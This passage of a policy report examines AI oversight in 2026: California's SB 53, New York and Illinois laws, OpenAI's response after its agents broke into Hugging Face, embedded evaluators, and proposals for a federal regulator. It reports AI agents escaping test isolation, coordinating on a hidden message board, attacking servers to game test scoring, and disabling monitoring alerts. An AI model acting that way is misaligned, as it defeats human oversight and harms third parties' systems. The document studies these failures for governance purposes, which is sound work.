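The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It only has to include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. State officials need expertise to judge from this whether the model's behaviour was an oddity or an early sign of something worse. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the monitoring records or examine the model.

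The office may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but it cannot order the company to stop using the model. The Attorney General can sue if the company reported the incident late or didn't follow its own framework, but otherwise SB 53 gives the state nothing to enforce. The public would see the incident only as part of an anonymized annual summary.

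If a company decides not to report an incident, the state will probably hear of it only from an employee. Members of the public may also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't require the office to read them, as it does for reports from developers.

### What the first year showed

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the first real incidents, the state said the event did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. The AI Act may not cover that incident because it happened during a test. California's law has a different gap, since nearly all of its definitions require deaths, injuries or damage on a huge scale. It therefore leaves out most near misses, which are often the best warning a regulator will get. Wiener now thinks choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 was a mistake.

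In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request shows that at least one former opponent had come to accept the law. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's proposals would have been strict enough.

The state had other ways to respond, but it used them only after the harm had occurred. In September the Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI for information about a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November the state sued the company.

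The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SB 53 makes publication compulsory but sets no minimum for how specific a framework must be. A company must describe its "approach" to each listed topic, and can do so in a few general sentences.

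Vague promises may even be legally safer for companies. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. If the accusation is true, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation shows one strength of the law, which is that outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. But it also gives other companies a reason to promise less, since a developer that had never committed to the assessments could not have broken that commitment.

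Several contributors to the California Report helped write Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which came out in November. The study treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from the rest. It defends the law as a first step that produces evidence while policymakers are still uncertain. But it finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models.

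Few people seem to have the necessary expertise, judging by where the study's contributors now work. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which now has at least one specialist to read the reports. Cuéllar, who also helped lead the California Report, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has gone to OpenAI. The state is recruiting from the same small group as the companies it oversees, though none of these moves is improper.

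Officials do not have to publish their first summary of incident reports until January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well companies report. Before that deadline, on 18 November 2026, the state government published recommendations for a much stronger law, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent tests during training, development and release. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut their models down. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

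In an analysis that ended in June, CSIS found that the kill switch no longer had much support. Five months later, after several escapes, the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 was proposing a version of it. Such a power would make the shortage of expertise more serious, because officials would have to decide within hours whether to shut down a model that thousands of businesses use. They would have no time to consult others, as they can when handling a 15-day-old report.

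### Registered auditors, but no required audits

California has begun to set up the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, then ordered state agencies to put both into effect quickly. The Governor's office says that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

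Neither step by itself requires a company to be audited. A 2025 California Legislature analysis of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one required by another state law. In July 2026, a California State Assembly analysis of SB 813 noted that California had not yet enacted any such requirement. Companies can choose to hire an auditor, as they could before. The November recommendations would make outside checks compulsory.

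There is a case for registering auditors before requiring audits. If the state had required audits first, developers would have hired whoever was available, and officials would have had no basis for rejecting a poor auditor. A registry lets the state find out who does this work and who pays them. But registration is not evidence of skill, and an auditor could meet every rule on independence and still miss a dangerous ability, because many of the risks still have no agreed tests. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers who want compulsory audits were still learning what evaluators do.

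Under the July version of SB 813, a new state commission would have written two sets of standards for these audits, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for best practice. Whoever writes the standards will need much of the technical understanding that SB 53 leaves to the companies.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, finds that all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Its final version covers the same developers as SB 53, but gives them only 72 hours to report most incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Legislators removed the act's whistleblower protections, which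 CSIS calls a missed opportunity because such protections are cheap and give early warning.

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in 2026, with the same deadlines as California's. The bill drew nearly unanimous support despite opposition from President Trump (Fortune, 2026). California and New York dropped independent audits from earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Illinois requires them. Illinois is therefore the best place to find out whether mandatory audits reveal things that companies leave out of their own reports.

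The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* argues that without a clear and trusted standard, the Illinois audits will be inconsistent or even meaningless. This concern is reasonable, and Illinois could help address it by using criteria from California's work on standards. California could also learn from the first Illinois audits before requiring its own.

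### Do companies set their own standard?

The most serious objection to disclosure laws is that companies choose the commitments they are held to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a developer could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A developer could also drop a commitment by publishing an updated framework. The group expects that, without outside verification, the state will enforce the law only in egregious cases.

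Bailey replies that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Public promises also put some pressure on companies. A company would have to explain an empty framework to its customers, insurers and staff, and give its reasons for weakening a promise.

This defence is much less convincing for a developer that doesn't care about its reputation for safety than for one that does, and SB 53 gives the state no way to reject the careless developer's framework. Until California can test models or require someone else to do so, it will depend on the companies for most of what it knows. The state conceded much of the objection in November, when it proposed baseline standards.

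### Do the state laws conflict?

Critics also complain that a company may soon face 50 different sets of rules. The Center for American Entrepreneurship quotes Daniel Didech, the lead sponsor of SB 315 in the Illinois House, as saying, "The states shouldn't be doing this." Didech preferred a federal law.

There is little evidence so far that state AI laws conflict. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reviewed state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus that could serve as a template for a federal law. CSIS compared nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. A developer could meet the reporting deadlines in California, New York and Illinois by following New York's, although it would have to check each state's definition of an incident. The Illinois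 audits add a real cost, but they do not require anything that California or New York forbids.

Conflicts between state laws could become more serious if states start controlling AI models instead of only requiring disclosure. Two states could set incompatible safety standards for the same model, or one could order a shutdown that affects users in every other state. Lawmakers wrote SB 53 with a federal law in mind. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under federal rules that are at least as strict, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

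## OpenAI in 2026: safety culture inside a developer

California relies on developers to report dangerous incidents, so it also relies on their engineers to notice problems and their managers to listen. OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how this worked inside one company. In July its AI agents broke into another company's servers. OpenAI then paused some of its training twice, wrote new safety rules and dismissed three safety researchers. California sued the company in November. OpenAI wrote much of the public account of these events, although outside investigators examined part of the evidence.

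The nuclear industry's guidance and the EU's Code of Practice describe similar signs of a safety culture. In such a culture, staff report problems, and the reports reach someone who can act. People can disagree with managers without risking their jobs. They stop work when they cannot tell whether it is safe, and the organisation changes after a failure.

### The warnings before the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, a research model it did not plan to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents escaped this isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

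OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been trying to solve tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off a cheat as a success. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

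OpenAI's incident report describes two months of earlier warnings. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They rebuilt the system, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents regained internet access early the next day.

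Responders had known about the message board for more than a week when the tests resumed, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand why it mattered. Those leaders could have acted on the information. Similarly, what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew about acid corrosion never reached the inspectors at Davis-Besse.

The incident report does not give the on-call staff's reasons. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have come to see such alerts as routine. If so, their advice was understandable, but the company was least likely to notice an escape during the tests where one was most dangerous.

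OpenAI took another week to discover the attack itself. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after another internal alert, and told the public a day later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded from the company's account that its monitoring had been inadequate. OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and had paid less attention to research.

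OpenAI's customers had better protection than its own research systems. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. But similar behaviour had appeared in May and June, so by July some people in the company were no longer surprised by it.

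Neither investigation explains why people let the tests continue. OpenAI says it is reviewing that separately, and its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the company's safeguards and response. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was disappointed by how little OpenAI reflected on decision-making and safety culture in its report. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI has published much less about how its managers behaved in July than about how its agents did. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, congressional investigators could name the managers who had approved a change and ask what they knew.

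### Stopping work

OpenAI halted the hacking test on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. On 18 August it slowed down more widely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Axios describes this as a two-week pause. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

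In the August pause, OpenAI was partly following its own written rule. Its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whatever the company's plans for release.

The second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited internet access, and did not resume until 1 October. A comparable warning in June had not led OpenAI to stop any tests.

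This is the best evidence that OpenAI learned from the summer. It is weaker evidence of a lasting safety culture, because by September journalists, the European Commission and California's Attorney General were all watching the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether people stop work because they have come to take warnings seriously or because another public failure would be disastrous.

### New rules for halting and containment

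Several of OpenAI's reforms address what went wrong in June. The company has expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Severe alerts go to on-call staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, staff should stop a test unless they can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. The NRC did the opposite at Davis-Besse, where it believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown over one. OpenAI's rule still leaves room for judgement, because people can convince themselves that an alarm is false, but a nervous junior engineer can now point to the rule.

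OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. By November OpenAI had also made it much easier to stop a model quickly, with a central system that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when the staff had time to stop the test and decided against it. It would matter more in an attack like the one on 11 July, when hundreds of agents joined in within hours.

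OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for, so the estimate is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, which are written arguments for safety, as an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

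OpenAI sets the standard for these safety cases and decides whether they meet it. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and a committee of the board oversees the decisions, but the company's leaders can reject the group's advice. This arrangement is not unusual, since someone has to decide, but it means a safety case only has to be strict enough to satisfy those leaders, unless an outsider can read it too.

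The company has also become more open about its failures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that on 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally. In October it disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which a company trying to hide its problems would be unlikely to volunteer.

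### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why. The fullest public account is an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly say what information was involved.

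Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, without giving further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

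The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some information, since details of how it trains models could help competitors and details of its security could help an attacker. If staff could decide what to share with outsiders, the company might give fewer outsiders access. But a company can easily use a confidentiality rule as a pretext for removing someone it finds inconvenient, and OpenAI has not published enough to rule that out.

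The dismissals could damage the safety culture even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may avoid talking to evaluators at all. OpenAI could reduce the harm by telling staff exactly what they may share with evaluators, and by letting its board committee or an outside lawyer review the case and publish a conclusion. An anonymous staff survey, which the EU's code suggests, would help show whether people still feel able to speak.

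The dismissals did not end METR's work at OpenAI. In November the company signed a new agreement with METR, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading.

### What the law required

The laws in force required few of the steps OpenAI took after July. California had said the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting, and lawyers doubted the EU's AI Act covered an escape during a test. OpenAI did have to answer the Commission's formal requests for information and California's subpoena. It also had to publish a safety framework and send California summaries of the risks from models it used internally. The METR investigation, both pauses and the new halting system were voluntary.

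OpenAI separates what the law demands from what it chooses to do. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the rules in California and Europe, but kept the older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds of computing power.

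This separation could matter in court because SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer that breaks its published framework. If a judge decided that only the newer document counts, the state might not be able to use that part of the law to enforce the promise to have safeguards in place before continuing with a Critical model. A company may have sensible reasons to keep its legal document narrow, but the public should know which promises the state can enforce.

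It is also unclear whether SB 53 would protect the researchers. The law probably covers safety researchers, but it protects reports to managers and public authorities, and METR is neither. As developers let in more outside evaluators, staff will tell those evaluators things that no whistleblower law was written to cover.

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He argues that the company is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community, and that its safety promises are deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

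OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives this some support, noting that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. But the fact that others have the same problem is a weak defence for a company that had seen the warnings in May and June.

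The lawsuit may also lead other developers to publish less, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures. He cites its October announcement that agents had disabled monitoring, and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring every developer to report such incidents, and by treating prompt reporting more leniently than concealment. OpenAI has moved in this direction. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) argued on the company's behalf that developers should have to notify organisations whose systems their models break into during development or testing.

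### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Embedded evaluators resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, except that they have no legal powers and the company can decide who comes in.

METR and Redwood's August investigation was an early, limited version of this. The three investigators, who accepted no payment, spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine researchers, and read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement. The investigators added a short statement telling readers whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that they could not mention. Other evaluators could copy this safeguard with little effort.

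In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access like that of employees, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The announcement compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

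| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | Four assessors at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Three people for six days, with data that OpenAI supplied | Six people with access close to an employee's | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Right to publish | Yes, including the terms of the arrangement | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but OpenAI may request a delay |
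| What the company can remove | Any other non-public information | Narrow redactions only | Confidential information |

On paper, METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the three. An evaluator with general access can follow up oddities nobody thought to ask about, whereas an agreed scope can exclude the most awkward question. The August investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI's newer arrangement uses four organisations with different methods, which are less likely to share a blind spot. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

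Even a narrow power to redact can matter, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October study showed. Readers of that study have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust the developer, but they still cannot check the result.

Access also gives investigators more evidence than they can read. Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to analyse them, with roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the AI analysts making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out that the analysts had lied. A government inspector with the same access but less technical skill would probably have learned far less in six days.

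Some observers want investigators to have much stronger rights. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. The commenter suggested that if companies refused, legislation could compel them after a sufficiently serious incident. METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Some proposals to slow AI development would also require embedded evaluators by law. For now, a developer can decline to renew its evaluators' access if it dislikes their findings.

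### What research says about practice inside companies

OpenAI is only one company, and it had an unusual year. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how AI companies behave, reviewing 161 empirical studies of people working in the industry. According to the review, practitioners had become more aware of the need for responsible AI, the work had become more professional and routine, and companies had adopted more guidelines and tools. But many practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often did not suit their daily work.

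This fits the summer's events at OpenAI quite well. The company already had a safety framework, an advisory group and a security team on call, but in June it lacked a clear rule for the person who had to interpret a strange alert.

Deng and colleagues also argue that expecting regulation can lead companies to build up their capacity for this work, which suggests that a law can influence habits before anyone enforces it. They recommend that policymakers write rules that companies can realistically carry out and that judge substance over procedure. The emphasis on substance is a warning about laws like SB 53, which a developer can satisfy largely by publishing documents.

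These findings are only suggestive. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers can learn from interviews how staff experience a new rule, but not how much the rule reduced risk. Most of the research concerns AI in general, including fairness and privacy. The review includes nothing after August 2025, so it cannot show the effect of SB 53 or of the EU's new enforcement powers, which both came later. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but are also closer to it than an independent panel would be.

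OpenAI's case is mixed. It produced its governance framework in May in response to the law, but changed how it runs models after an accident. In September it endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The prospect of stricter laws may also have encouraged the company to act first.

### Can a safety culture survive competition?

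Sceptics argue that no safety culture can hold for long in a company that has to raise money and keep up with rivals. Even if its managers want to be careful, they say, the board will eventually replace them with people who delay less. On this view, OpenAI's reforms are a reaction to bad publicity and will fade once attention moves elsewhere.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its leaders said that pausing was a competitive disadvantage and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to the AI-assisted summary in ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They want developers to agree on common thresholds at which each must show that its safeguards are adequate. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory rules, but also wrote that "Laws alone will not make advanced AI safe" and that laboratories need sound practices of their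 own.

The pauses show that a developer can bear some commercial cost for safety, but not how much. The second lasted 11 days, about a tenth of METR's estimate of how long AI models' time horizon takes to double. OpenAI could make up that time fairly easily. It also released Astra within weeks of the first pause, allegedly without some of the risk assessments it had promised. No leading developer has faced the harder test of stopping for several months while a competitor launched a better model.

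A law that made every developer stop under the same conditions would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. It would help most with decisions that executives make deliberately, such as when to release a model, and less with mistakes like the one on 27 June. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the on-call staff kept the test running to beat a rival. They had found agents using a message board that should not have existed, but apparently did not think it was dangerous.

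## The American proposals for a federal AI regulator

No federal statute in the United States specifies when a frontier developer must stop a test or delay a release. But in the summer of 2026 the government used export controls to restrict one leading developer's models and informal pressure to restrict another's. By autumn the Treasury, members of both parties in Congress, the heads of three AI companies and several academics had proposed more orderly systems of oversight. Their plans differ mainly over who would employ the experts and who could stop a model.

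### What the government could already do

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and it called for a single national framework. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal state laws, and California's SB 53 took effect as planned a few weeks later.

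On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on federal oversight of AI. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed signing a similar one because he had concerns about the policy (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order*, 2026). Under the order, developers may give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). National security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of hacking, but no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order also covers a voluntary cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry and the defence of federal computer systems (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

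In early August the White House went through the detailed framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The consultant Alex Goryachev describes the framework in a blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). The government promises to protect the companies' intellectual property, and the threshold that decides which models qualify is classified. Classifying the threshold may keep adversaries from learning what worries officials, but it also prevents the public from checking whether a developer should have submitted a model and didn't.

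The government's two interventions went much further than this voluntary scheme. Ten days after the June order, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, as Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

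In June, officials used an export law to take two models off the market, so a lack of legal power was not the main problem. But they had no published standard for deciding that a model was too dangerous, and the companies had no settled procedure for contesting the decision. Without these, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government prevented serious harm or delayed useful products for little reason.

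### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, set out the standards body he had called for at the G7 summit. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces the industry's rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. Such a body has much more power than INPO, the nuclear industry's peer reviewer, because membership is compulsory and its rules have the force of law.

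The new body would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks that it would keep updating, rather than by computing power. Developers would submit a frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, for attempts to get around safeguards, and for signs of deception. It would revise the tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help write the tests at first, but the body would later keep some secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

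Industry would provide most of the regulator's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Reviews would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would cover foreign models and models with public weights, but would exempt less capable models from startups and universities. If the danger became serious enough, the regulator could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

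Starting with a voluntary stage makes sense because a compulsory test that measured the wrong things would delay harmless models and approve dangerous ones. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or set a deadline for deciding. If developers had a lot of influence over that decision, the voluntary stage could last for years. Congress could avoid this by writing a date into the law and requiring the body to justify any postponement.

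A review before release would also miss some of the most serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, and OpenAI never planned to release one of the two models involved. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, would have the body also examine training and require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff used them.

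### How industry money could buy expertise

A self-regulatory organisation can hire people whom a government agency cannot afford. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. A hundred of them would cost $100 million, more than six times the 2026 budget of CAISI, the federal centre that tests models. In practice, Congress also does not let civil servants earn that much. Thomas proposes that the organisation employ its staff full time, so that they are loyal to it rather than to any one developer, and borrow engineers from developers for the committees that draft rules.

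Thomas would also give each company's safety officers a formal role outside the company. They would form a committee across all the companies that could communicate directly with the body's board, and those who approve safety evaluations might need a licence from the body. Of all the American proposals, this one bears most directly on safety culture. It might not protect the officers enough, because Boeing's delegates also represented an outside authority while working for the company, and many felt undue pressure. But an officer who lost a job could take the licence to another developer, and the body could revoke it if the officer approved a false report. Staff would also know that they were allowed to report a danger to at least one outside body, which was in doubt at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers.

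The government would still need its own experts. Thomas expects that, without pressure, the industry would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. So in his design, the supervising agency could demand a new rule by a deadline, and write one itself if the industry's version was inadequate. The threat to step in is credible only if the agency has people who can recognise a weak rule and write a better one. The FAA could overrule Boeing's delegates at any time, but it had too few staff to judge when an intervention was needed.

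The Treasury's plan reportedly chose the SEC as supervisor, and the SEC has long experience of overseeing self-regulatory organisations. But Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and the security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats, which is a reason to doubt the choice. He would build the supervisor around CAISI's model testers, keep it in the Commerce Department, and separate it from the standards institute that now houses CAISI.

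### Five unresolved questions

Three specialists examined the FINRA model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. One had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and another had advised the government's standards institute on AI. They consider the model reasonable but think its success depends on five unresolved questions about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

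Their worry about independence comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities turned out to be nearly worthless. A body funded by developers might be similarly reluctant to fail their models. FINRA tries to prevent this with a board on which public governors outnumber industry governors, currently by 12 to 10. The specialists say concerns still persist because public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

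Thomas would also give independent governors a majority, and would have the developers jointly elect the industry's governors so that no company owned a seat. But a candidate for an independent seat would need the support of most of the industry governors as well as most of the independent ones. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but letting the companies veto the people who are supposed to check them seems too great a concession. The supervisor's own veto would be a weak remedy, because blocking bad candidates would not help it seat a good one whom the companies had rejected.

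The source of the money matters as much as the seats. Thomas would collect it from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. The Council's specialists want a stricter separation, in which industry could pay for shared testing equipment but no money from AI companies should influence the definition of "safe". This is sensible because a small change in a definition can be worth a great deal to a company and is hard for outsiders to notice. But this separation would probably require public money, and unreliable public funding is one of the problems that a self-regulatory organisation is meant to solve.

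National security poses a problem that FINRA has never faced. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous. It could end up serving the intelligence agencies instead of the public if it worked too closely with them, but if it kept too far away, the country might first learn of a model's dangerous ability from an adversary.

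On legitimacy, the specialists doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. They also think the public would distrust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The second point is less persuasive as an argument about the body's design, because experts in biological weapons have no special knowledge of unemployment, and a body with a narrow task is easier to hold to account.

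Access is the easiest of the five to settle by law. Outside testers currently need the developer's permission to see a model, must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and have to ask again for the next release. A statute could guarantee access, but it could not increase the number of people who know how to test frontier models, most of whom already work for companies.

Measurement is the hardest problem. Models reach the top of existing benchmarks, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate soon means little for a system that keeps changing. An examiner inspecting a broker can check whether a client's money is in the account, but nobody yet has an equally direct way to check whether a model would deceive its users. Paying engineers $1 million a year does not guarantee that they will find one.

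### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the independence of agencies

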